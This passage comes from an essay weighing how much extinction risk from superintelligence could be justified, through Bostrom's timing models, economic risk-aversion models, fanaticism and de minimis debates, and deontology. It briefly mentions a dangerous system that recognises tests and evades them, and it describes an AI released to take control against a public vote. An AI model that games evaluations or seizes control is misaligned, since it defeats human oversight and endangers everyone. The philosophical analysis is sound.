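Bostrom reaches 97% by comparing immediate launch with never launching at all. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeded, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launch kills everyone, launching increases expected lifespan when

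(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%.

This result depends largely on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the same calculation would put the highest acceptable risk at 33%. A year's delay would then be justified if it reduced extinction risk by more than about a quarter of a percentage point, because each person who died during the delay would lose only 20 years instead of centuries.

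The acceptable risk also depends on how much people value distant years. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He also considers discounting future years by 3% annually, so that a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. At that rate, and with no improvement in the quality of life, his formulas lower the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence were twice as good, it would be 72%.

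Those percentages all apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If developers can launch later, after more safety work, present people should wait as long as each year's work lowers the risk enough to outweigh the deaths that occur that year. Suppose the risk is 10% and each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is more than the 0.7 or 0.8 points needed to make up for a year's deaths. Waiting remains worthwhile for between four and five years, until the risk is about 6%.

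Under Bostrom's basic timing model, launching at once would be the best choice in this example. The model assumes that one person in 40 dies every year, which gives people 40 more years on average. But the real death rate is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are decades from death. The model therefore overstates the harm of short delays by more than a factor of three, and in this example it favors waiting only if the risk is above 19%.

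In a more elaborate version of the model, the best policy is often a pause of months or a few years just before full deployment. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest at that stage, when researchers can study the finished system. In his model of testing, a system with a 50% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test half the time, and one almost certain to cause it almost always fails. This assumes that tests expose dangerous systems. If a dangerous system can recognise tests, the early launches that are optimal in the model are riskier than they appear.

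In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves future generations out of it. According to an opening note in the online version, he originally planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but left this to later work that "might never get done".

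When future generations are included, most deaths from ageing no longer count heavily against delay, because new people are born and the population continues. The main remaining reason not to wait is the chance that something else ends humanity in the meantime. Even so, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept still more risk, so making AI safer could encourage them to launch sooner.

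### How much risk greater wealth could justify

Economists have also asked how much risk a planner who cares about human welfare should accept if AI would make everyone much richer but might kill them all. The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives.

Economists use a curve to relate consumption to wellbeing, or utility. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how sharply this curve bends. A coefficient of 1 gives logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can rise without limit. If the coefficient is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed.

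Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones takes the value of life from studies of what Americans will pay for safety, which put a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. The expected loss from running the AI for a year is therefore 1% of six times yearly consumption, or 6%, which is less than the 10% gain. The society keeps running the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption, when the expected loss equals the gain.

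With logarithmic utility, the planner stops only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. With a coefficient of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the total risk is 2%.

The result is just as sensitive to the annual risk of extinction. If that risk is 2%, running the AI brings a loss equal to 12% of consumption and a gain of only 10%, so even the planner with logarithmic utility never runs it. Jones calls both annual risks "completely made up" and uses them to show how the answer changes.

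A ceiling on wellbeing matters most if AI could make people almost infinitely rich. On Jones's scale, the wellbeing of an average American today is 6. With a coefficient of 2, the ceiling is 7, so unlimited wealth would raise wellbeing by only a sixth. A planner would therefore never accept a chance of extinction above one in seven, however fast the economy grew.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a gamble in which an AI takes over society's important decisions. If the AI's goals match human welfare, consumption grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If they do not, everyone dies immediately. With logarithmic utility, a planner who discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year accepts up to a 45% chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner accepts only 0.28%, and with a coefficient of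 2, about 0.001%.

These last two figures are so low partly because of curvature and partly because the model sets wellbeing to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a coefficient of 1.5, wellbeing is then already within half a percent of its maximum, so AI can add almost nothing to it. At this coefficient, the model also implies that people value a year of life at about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With a coefficient of 2, the figure is about 47,000 years.

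The table below shows the published results and the results for the same gamble if the planner values a year of life at six years of consumption.

| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Highest accepted extinction risk, as published | With a year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Sharper curvature still makes the planner more cautious, but most of the extreme caution disappears. The economic models therefore do not show that a realistic planner would accept almost no risk, but they also do not support going ahead regardless of the risk. A planner who accepts a risk of at most 8% should refuse if the risk is 10%, the figure Hinton considers not unreasonable.

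Growiec and Prettner have a stronger case when they argue that society spends too little on safety. Their planner with logarithmic utility accepts a 45% extinction risk if the only alternative is to do without the AI, but would also give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, to remove a 10% risk. These choices are consistent because the planner can prefer the gamble to having no AI and still give up a great deal for better odds. When consumption grows by 30% a year, it grows eightfold in about seven years, so the sacrifice puts people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been.

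More patient planners can accept more extinction risk. With logarithmic utility, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1% raises the accepted risk from 45% to 69%. The planner faces the danger once, at the start, but benefits from the growth forever, so giving the future more weight increases the value of the growth as well as the loss from extinction. Total utilitarians who object to discounting therefore cannot assume that removing it would lower the accepted risk in these models.

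The ceiling on the benefits of wealth does not apply to longer life. Jones points out that deaths avoided through better medicine are "in the same units" as deaths from extinction. An extra car adds little to the life of someone who already has three, but an extra decade of good health might add as much as the decade before it. If AI doubled everyone's remaining lifespan and people valued all those years equally, present people would break even at a 50% risk of extinction. In the models, medical gains therefore do more than added wealth to justify accepting a large risk.

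Averages also don't show how interests differ between people. According to Jones, poor people should be more willing to gamble for a higher standard of living, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom likewise expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch. A utilitarian adds these interests together, so a launch that makes the young worse off in expectation could still be right if the old gain enough. Growiec and Prettner warn that in practice a few political leaders and company heads may decide, and that such people seem unusually willing to take risks.

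These models are also easy to get wrong. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to study when society should pause AI. In August 2025, he reported that a coding error had affected those results and that the corrected code showed some cases in which a pause was best. The error affected which choice was best within the model, which is a separate issue from whether the model is realistic.

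### Whether there is a long future to lose

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to last for an extremely long time. For it to survive a billion years on average, the chance of extinction from all causes would have to be about one in ten million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk think the current chance is far higher. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that if they are right, reducing any one risk is less valuable, because humanity would probably die out soon from something else.

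His simplest model gives every century the same extinction risk r and every century that humanity survives the same value v. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, humanity can expect four more centuries' worth of value, and removing all the risk from this century would raise that to five. If r is 1%, removing this century's risk raises the expected total from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is exactly one century's worth in both cases because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel.

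This lowers the expected loss from a one in a million risk of extinction. Eight billion people who each live for 80 years make up about 10 billion lives per century. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, surviving this one is worth about five centuries, or 50 billion lives. An extra one in a million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of about 50,000 lives, instead of the 10 billion that follow from Bostrom's figure. That is still six times the 8,000 expected deaths among people alive now, but no longer astronomical.

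The usual reply is that humanity is passing through an exceptionally dangerous period. If the risk is 20% this century but only one in a million in every later century, humanity can expect to last about a million centuries once it gets through this one, which restores nearly all of the long future. Thorstad answers that for this reply to work, the risk would have to fall soon, by several orders of magnitude, and stay low for a very long time. He does not think growing wealth or settling other planets gives us good reason to expect this.

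Well-designed superintelligence might be a better reason to think the future will be safe, since Bostrom expects it to help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. But someone who relies on it for safety has to want humanity to build it eventually. The long future is then a clearer reason to build AI carefully than to never build it.

Thorstad's argument does not show that the gamble is worth taking either. A high background risk shortens the expected future, which reduces both the benefits people would get from AI and what they would lose through extinction. Growiec and Prettner show that a constant background risk works like a higher discount rate if AI does not change that risk. In their model with logarithmic utility, raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% lowers the accepted extinction risk from 45% to 34%. Assumptions about later centuries also do not affect the 8,000 expected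 deaths among people alive now.

### AI as humanity's successor

Total utilitarianism gives no species' wellbeing special weight, so a universe full of happy machines could be as good as one full of happy people, or better. In that case, the loss from human extinction would include the lives of the people killed, but not necessarily the value of the long future that Parfit and Bostrom had in mind. Some people in the AI industry go further and believe that machines should replace us, a view its critics call successionism.

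The extreme case resembles an old objection to utilitarianism, in which a hypothetical "utility monster" gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian should give it everything. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and argue that AI systems could be among them. According to AI Frontiers, the paper discusses a compromise in which the machines receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Because the universe is so large, even that share could support a great many people.

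The *Suicidal Compassion* essay from September 2026 argues that this way of thinking endangers humanity. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps no utilitarian at an AI company would endorse extinction, but expresses concern about what they would do if they had to choose. If the public voted to keep humans in charge and limit AI's power, a utilitarian who expected machines to create far more wellbeing might see the vote as a disastrous mistake. They might then release a system able to take control, accepting some chance that everyone would die.

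The essay is right that nothing in total utilitarianism rules out replacing humanity if the replacement contains enough wellbeing. In a forced choice, the theory requires choosing the larger sum. The evidence that people in the industry would act on this is weaker. AI Frontiers cites an estimate by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that another 5% accept it because they expect AI to be fitter for survival. These figures are one person's impressions, not survey results. The essay also lists friendships and marriages between people at AI companies and leading figures in effective altruism, a movement with utilitarian leanings. These ties show that the ideas are familiar in the industry, but not what anyone would do with them.

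A utilitarian can also reject the gamble on utilitarian grounds. Nobody knows whether machines can feel anything, and a machine that killed everyone would probably have goals that its makers had failed to control. There is no particular reason to expect it to fill the universe with happy minds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a machine would create a future as good as the one humanity would have had. On Bostrom's figure, the expected loss from a one in a million risk of extinction then falls from 10 billion future lives to 9 billion, which changes little.

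But suppose instead that replacement has a 10% chance of producing a future a thousand times better than humanity's. Being replaced then has a hundred times the expected value of surviving, and a total utilitarian who believed this should welcome extinction unless humans would create the same machines themselves. If they would, the best outcome is for humans to survive and share the universe with the machines, since sharing loses almost none of the machines' wellbeing. Human survival and maximizing total wellbeing conflict only if people refuse to create such machines or to give them most of the resources, as in the essay's vote example.

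On a person-affecting view, this argument fails because the happiness of machines that do not yet exist does not benefit the eight billion people who would die. But that view also allows Bostrom's argument that those people might rationally accept a high risk for the sake of much longer lives.

AI Frontiers proposes a different theory, Eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely connected they are to us. This allows parents to care more about their own children than about strangers, and people to care more about humanity than about machines. The theory avoids the conclusion that machines should replace us, but it also gives little weight to people a million years from now, because our connection to them is very weak. Anyone who adopts Eigenism to protect humanity must therefore give up much of Parfit's reason for thinking that extinction would be so much worse than a war that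 killed 99% of us.

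## Whether very small probabilities should count

If 10⁵² people could live in the future, as Bostrom's largest estimates suggest, an act that lowers the risk of extinction by only one in 10⁴² saves ten billion lives in expectation. A total utilitarian should therefore prefer it to saving a billion people for certain. Many philosophers think a theory that implies this must be wrong, but the theories that avoid it also have strange consequences.

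### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named the problem "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice the money tomorrow. Pascal does not believe him and refuses. The mugger keeps raising his offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life.

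Suppose Pascal gives this promise one chance in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) of being true. His expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁵, or 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than his wallet. If he lowers the probability to one in 10³⁰, the mugger can promise 10³³ days for the same expected gain. As long as value has no upper limit and the probability is above zero, some promise will be large enough, and the mugger can repeat the offer the next day.

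Pascal might answer that larger promises are less believable. This protects him only if a promise a thousand times larger is at least a thousand times less likely to be kept. The economist Robin Hanson suggested why that might be so. Very few people can ever decide the fate of vast numbers of others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should doubt it, and doubt it more as the numbers grow. Yudkowsky replied that someone who reasoned this way would have to reject even overwhelming evidence. Even if the developers of advanced AI did hold the fate of all future generations, under Hanson's rule they should not believe it.

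### Three ways to answer the devil

Pascal could also refuse to pay for such a small chance. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows what a theory must give up to allow this. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², or about 99.8%. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a thousandth of its value, so each looks like an excellent trade. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

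The general argument runs as follows.

1. For any ticket, some other ticket with a slightly lower probability and a much larger prize is better.
2. If B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Philosophers call this transitivity.
3. Enough slight reductions will bring a probability from certainty down to any level above zero.

It follows that, for any certain good and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of winning is better than the certain good if the prize is large enough. This view is called fanaticism, though Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness.

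The third premise is arithmetic, so anyone who rejects fanaticism must reject one of the other two. Rejecting the first leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. A timid theory holds that, at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. Rejecting the second, transitivity, allows a person to prefer every ticket to the one before and still prefer the first ticket to the last. Such a person might pay a small fee for each swap and another to get the first ticket back, and end up with the ticket they started with and less money.

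The same argument works with years of suffering. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even less plausible there, because an extra year of misery does not seem less bad after many others. A theory that was timid about suffering would sometimes imply that we should not replace a disaster with a vastly smaller but slightly more likely one.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that fanaticism is the least bad option. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, so a donor who follows it will almost certainly let someone die and achieve nothing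 in return.

Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong, but he doubts that people's intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. He cites studies in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Because people in these studies ignored differences that clearly matter, the results are a good reason to distrust the intuition that a 1% risk of extinction is negligible. They are weaker evidence that people's intuitions are wrong about a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

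He also argues that theories without fanaticism make present choices depend on remote events that nobody can affect. If value has a ceiling, the importance of helping people now can depend on how close the world already is to that ceiling, so a donor might have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Beckstead and Thomas similarly argue that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could not plausibly become trivial just because many good things happened long ago in distant galaxies.

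Wilkinson adds that these theories often fail to rank options as a person already knows she would if she learned more. She might know that any discovery about the past would lead her to choose the risky charity, yet under these theories she could not prefer it before the discovery. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he defends the Egyptian argument against objections by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

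Fanaticism has strange results too. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A player who maximizes expected value would therefore give back any prize for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatical theory must rank some game of this kind above all of its own prizes. The only way to avoid this is to deny that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

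A fanatic must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to every finite good. If a minute chance of a long enough life beats a guaranteed lifespan, the same chance of an endless life must beat it too. For a fanatic, speculation about infinite futures could therefore settle whether to build advanced AI, and the eight billion people alive today would carry no weight in the decision. It is unclear which choice this speculation would favor, since AI might make endless life possible or destroy the people who would have achieved it.

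There is a middle position between always accepting long shots and always refusing them. According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a general rejection of fanaticism leads people through a series of options, each preferred to the last, to one they consider worse than the first, unless they give up some very plausible principles. Tarsney suggests that skeptics instead consider permissivism, on which some of these options are neither better nor worse than each other. In Pascal's mugging, Pascal could then refuse to pay without having to say that paying would be a mistake.

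### Ignoring small probabilities

Under a de minimis rule, people ignore any probability below some small level. The idea goes back at least to 1714, when the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that people should treat very small probabilities as zero.

Bradley Monton, a philosopher who defends the rule, starts from the usual argument for maximising expected value, which is that it produces better results in the long run. If someone takes the same gamble often enough, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. But people live only once, and not long enough to take a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble a quadrillion times. Wilkinson replies that how the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so gains and losses can average out across all of them even if they don't within one person's lifetime. This reply works better for charitable donations than for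 extinction, because if one gamble in the series kills everyone, nobody on Earth is left to make the later gambles that were supposed to balance it.

Nicholas J. J. Smith gives a different argument for ignoring very small probabilities. People cannot calculate probabilities exactly, so any decision rule must allow a margin of error. Everyone agrees that people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. With a margin of error, they may also ignore outcomes with a probability just above zero. Wilkinson objects that this new rule needs a margin of error too. If people may ignore probabilities below one in a million, they may also ignore those below two in a million, then three, and eventually any probability.

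Smith's own version would still require Pascal to count the mugger's promise. It allows the cut-off to vary and, when there are only finitely many possible outcomes, puts it below the probability of the least likely one. Pascal faces only two outcomes, so the cut-off would fall below the one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger keeps his promise.

A fixed cut-off stops the mugger, but someone has to choose it. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. With that cut-off, a government could ignore an extinction risk with almost 800,000 expected deaths. Any cut-off also makes tiny differences in probability matter enormously. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives fell just below the cut-off, it would count for less than a chance just above it of creating a single life.

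The results also depend on how people divide up the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten more happy years covers countless slightly different ways those years could go, each extremely unlikely. If each counts as a separate outcome, the rule ignores them all and the offer is worthless. Similarly, if a 1% extinction risk is divided among a million equally likely scenarios, each with its own date and cause, each has a probability of one in 100 million, and the rule ignores the entire risk.

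Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. The scenarios in which everyone dies stay together in this ranking, so splitting them into less likely scenarios does not change whether they count. But the rule still needs a cut-off, and still accepts long shots with probabilities just above that.

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a rule of ignoring risks below some probability cut-off will either ignore risks that nobody should ignore, such as the sure death of a person, or be impossible for ordinary people to apply. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million and a product exposes each of ten million people to a one-in-two-million risk of death. Each person's risk is below the cut-off, yet we should expect about five deaths, and the chance of at least one is over 99%.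 We could avoid this by adding up all the risks before comparing them with the cut-off, but then we would need to know about every risk, including those too small to notice, and the rule would no longer save us any work.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, describe this as a choice between applying the de minimis rule locally and globally. They were responding to Aven and Seif, who had defended the rule as useful for handling risk in practice. It can be useful in that way, and the British safety regulator's one-in-a-million level works much like it. But that level concerns the yearly risk to one individual, so it gives no reason to disregard a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together.

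### Putting a ceiling on value

Another way to stop the mugger is to hold that value has an upper limit. If no outcome can be worth more than 10¹⁶ lives, a one-in-10²⁰ chance is never worth more than a ten-thousandth of a life, however much the mugger promises. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction could still matter a great deal. This limit differs from the one in the economic models, which capped how much wealth could improve a single person's life but not the value of additional lives.

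The main drawback is extreme caution, even when the probabilities aren't small. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, ten billion years of happy life already comes very close to the limit, and a person chooses between two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives ten billion years of happiness and tails gives an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives 10⁸⁰ years of happiness and tails gives an hour and one second of misery. Under the theory, the first gamble is better, because avoiding one second of misery counts for more than the vast increase in happy life. With a higher limit, the same problem arises at larger numbers.

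### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Perhaps the mistake is judging a gamble only by its average outcome. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) uses the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species as much as the last. She can visit a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The average at the second is 50, but it seems reasonable to prefer the first.

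The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows this preference. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. The weight is r(p), a function of the probability p of doing at least that well, and it reflects the person's attitude to risk. For a cautious person, r(p) might be p². The second reserve is then worth 0 + (0.5)² × 100, or 25 birds, so Sheila chooses the certain 49. If r(p) is p¹·⁵, she is less cautious and values the second reserve at about 35.

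This does not stop the mugger. With r(p) = p², a chance of one in 10¹⁵ has a weight of one in 10³⁰, so he only has to promise more. Beckstead and Thomas note that the theory avoids fanaticism only if utility has an upper limit, which brings back the previous problem.

Caution increases the weight of a small chance of the worst outcome. With r(p) = p², a 1% chance of it has a weight of 1 − 0.99², or almost 2%. If extinction is the worst outcome, a person this cautious should therefore give a small chance of it about twice the weight it has in an expected value calculation.

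Pettigrew's result depends on some possible outcome being worse than extinction. Humanity might survive for a billion years in misery, for example as slaves of a small oligarchy. He compares four possible futures, counting a year of extraordinarily happy life as one unit of value. The table below gives his values and probabilities, and the weights for r(p) = p¹·⁵.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a cautious person |
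|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so preventing extinction has the higher expected value. But the cautious person gives the miserable future almost five times as much weight as the happy one. Pettigrew compares a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 with one that raises it by the same amount, and finds that this person should donate to the second. He leaves open whether we should accept this conclusion or reject the values or the moral theory that lead to it.

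Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any initial probability of extinction, but it also depends on both extreme futures being very unlikely. If both were a thousand times more likely, with the happy future at 1% and the miserable one at 0.01%, their weights would be one in 1,000 and about one in 6,700. The same cautious person should then try to prevent extinction.

Pettigrew suggests that even people who do not mind risk may have to act cautiously on behalf of others. In one of his examples, the leader of eight roped hikers must decide whether to attempt a dangerous climb before she can consult them. Five would accept the risk and three would not, and he thinks she should turn back. Many people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so their attitudes might count in favour of hastening extinction.

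Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute each part of this argument. They think the hikers' leader should turn back because she would otherwise expose people to serious harm without their consent, not because she should be as cautious as the most cautious person. They also doubt that anyone could take future people's attitudes to risk into account, because present choices affect who will exist. They imagine a woman who could have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first child would face an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up to dislike risk. The second would certainly have a satisfied life and would grow up to enjoy risk. She should have had the other child, whichever one she has, if her choice is judged by that child's attitude to risk.

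Their practical objection is that hastening extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. Working directly against permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming would make that future less likely without killing anyone. Voluntary extinction would need everyone to cooperate, so any realistic attempt would involve war, engineered diseases or dangerous AI. Any of these could leave survivors in a worse world, and an AI that failed to kill everyone might still take control. This is a strong reply to the advice to hasten extinction, but a cautious utilitarian may still fear some kinds of survival more than extinction.

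Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find a case in which risk-weighting counts against waiting. Two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, and otherwise both will become dystopias. With r(p) = p², a utopia worth 100 and a dystopia worth −100, letting civilisation continue on one planet has a value of −2, slightly worse than the zero for extinction. Humanity can end its own civilisation now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Humanity loses nothing by waiting and might avoid a second gamble that is too risky under the theory. Yet under the same theory, ending civilisation now has a value of −2 and waiting has a value of −15.5. This is a serious weakness in a guide to decisions about AI, because a main reason for delay is that people may gain better options later.

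### Whether extinction from AI is a tiny-probability case

Pascal's mugger relied on a probability of one in a quadrillion. Many estimates of the extinction risk from AI are 1% or higher. A 1% risk is a hundred times Buffon's cut-off and means 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. People can take that risk seriously without being fanatics or counting future generations, just as Häggström's taxi passenger can refuse a 1% risk to four people without doing either. A skeptic who thinks the true figure is far lower disagrees about the evidence, not about how to treat small probabilities. Any very low estimate must also allow for the chance of error that Ord and colleagues describe.

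A single decision can change the probability of extinction by much less than the total risk. The table below starts with a total risk of 10% and divides it equally among fifty releases, as in the earlier example. The last two rows use invented figures for what one person might contribute.

| Decision | Change in extinction risk | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow all fifty releases | 10% | 800 million |
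| Whether to make one release | 0.2% | 16 million |
| Whether one engineer contributes a ten-thousandth of the risk of that release | 1 in 5 million | 1,600 |
| Whether one citizen signs a petition that slightly lowers the total risk | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 |

A cut-off of one in a million would let each engineer ignore their own contribution, even though together they create the full 0.2% risk. A de minimis rule should therefore apply to a project's combined risk. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she argues that people can ignore small probabilities, and so resist Pascal's mugging, without giving up concern for the far future.

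But the difference an individual makes can be smaller or larger than their share of the total. Resigning might change the risk by much less than one in five million if an equally able engineer would take over the work within a week, or by more than that if it persuaded others to leave.

Even very small changes in extinction risk can matter when only people alive today are counted. At the British figure of about £2 million per life, the 0.008 lives that signing the petition saves on average are worth £16,000, which far outweighs the trouble of signing. But an act that changes the risk by less than about one in eight billion saves less than one present life on average, so a large sacrifice is hard to justify for the sake of people alive today. Someone who asked a donor to give up everything for a one-in-10³⁰ reduction in extinction risk would have to count an enormous number of future lives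 and defend something close to fanaticism. A government deciding whether to allow a 1% risk does not have to do either.

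## Duties, rights and consent

A surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. Total wellbeing would rise, but nearly everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it, because the visitor has a right not to be killed. The calculations in the last two sections left out such rights. On a deontological view, a company may not risk eight billion lives merely because the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. But deontologists have to explain what would be wrong with causing extinction, and whether a risk that may never harm anyone wrongs the people exposed to it.

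### What would be wrong with causing extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process in which the last people die, from being extinct, the state that follows. On equivalence views, any wrong lies entirely in the process. If an AI killed everyone, the wrong would be the eight billion killings, but if everyone freely chose not to have children, there would be no wrong. On further-loss views, such as Parfit's, the absence of humanity afterwards is bad as well as the deaths. Torres also describes pro-extinctionist views, on which a world without people would be better, though most people who hold these views condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

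Extinction is still a serious matter on equivalence views. Torres, who largely accepts such a view, adds that the last generation might suffer more than the victims of other disasters, because they would know that no one would live after them.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches an equivalence view from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only individuals' own reasons count for rejecting a principle. Finneron-Burns considers four reasons against extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or early death, and traumatise them. She accepts only the last two, because people who never exist have no standpoint from which to reject a principle, and the end of civilisation does not in itself harm any particular person.

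Those two reasons are enough to condemn releasing an AI that kills everyone, since each victim could reject a principle that allowed it. So a deontologist can object to the release without relying on the disputed value of future lives.

*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) objects that nothing in contractualism itself prevents merely possible people from having a claim to exist. It draws on Parfit's view that coming into existence can be good for a person even if never existing would not have been bad for them. If this is right, extinction would wrong far more people than it killed. But a couple who decide against having a child would then seem to owe that child an explanation, and most deontologists want to leave the couple free to make that choice.

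Johann Frick avoids this difficulty. He agrees with Finneron-Burns that unborn people have no claim to exist, but he holds that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake. He thinks we have reason to preserve a species that can respond to moral reasons, create art and do science. Valuing humanity in this way does not require making it as large as possible, just as someone who loves a language wants people to go on speaking it but need not want as many speakers as possible. Frick's account therefore treats extinction as a further loss without multiplying that loss by Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives. It provides no way to weigh the loss against other things.

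*Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener, 2021) draws related reasons from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. On this view, humanity as a whole has a duty to continue the species, although individuals may remain celibate. People who died out through a technology they could not control would be guilty of pride for taking on a decision about life and death that belongs to God. They would also have destroyed the most valuable part of the physical creation. Riedener thinks that people who do not believe in God can hold versions of all three ideas. Hans Jonas, for example, based a secular duty to preserve humanity on people's capacity for responsibility.

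Extinction might also wrong the dead. In another paper, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that earlier generations sacrificed their lives and livelihoods for posterity, and that ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns replies that the argument is unclear about when a sacrifice achieves its purpose. A soldier who died to free his grandchildren still freed them if humanity ends a century later. Earlier generations also hoped for cures and prosperity, which AI developers promise to deliver, so a duty to carry on those generations' projects does not clearly count against taking risks.

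These accounts disagree most about extinction that everyone agrees to. Finneron-Burns would find nothing wrong with it if it harmed nobody against their will. Frick would still consider the end of humanity a loss, even if every living person had accepted it.

### Harm that nobody intends

AI developers do not intend to kill anyone. Under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Aquinas, a person may sometimes cause a harm that they foresee but do not intend. Aquinas's example is killing an attacker in self-defence.

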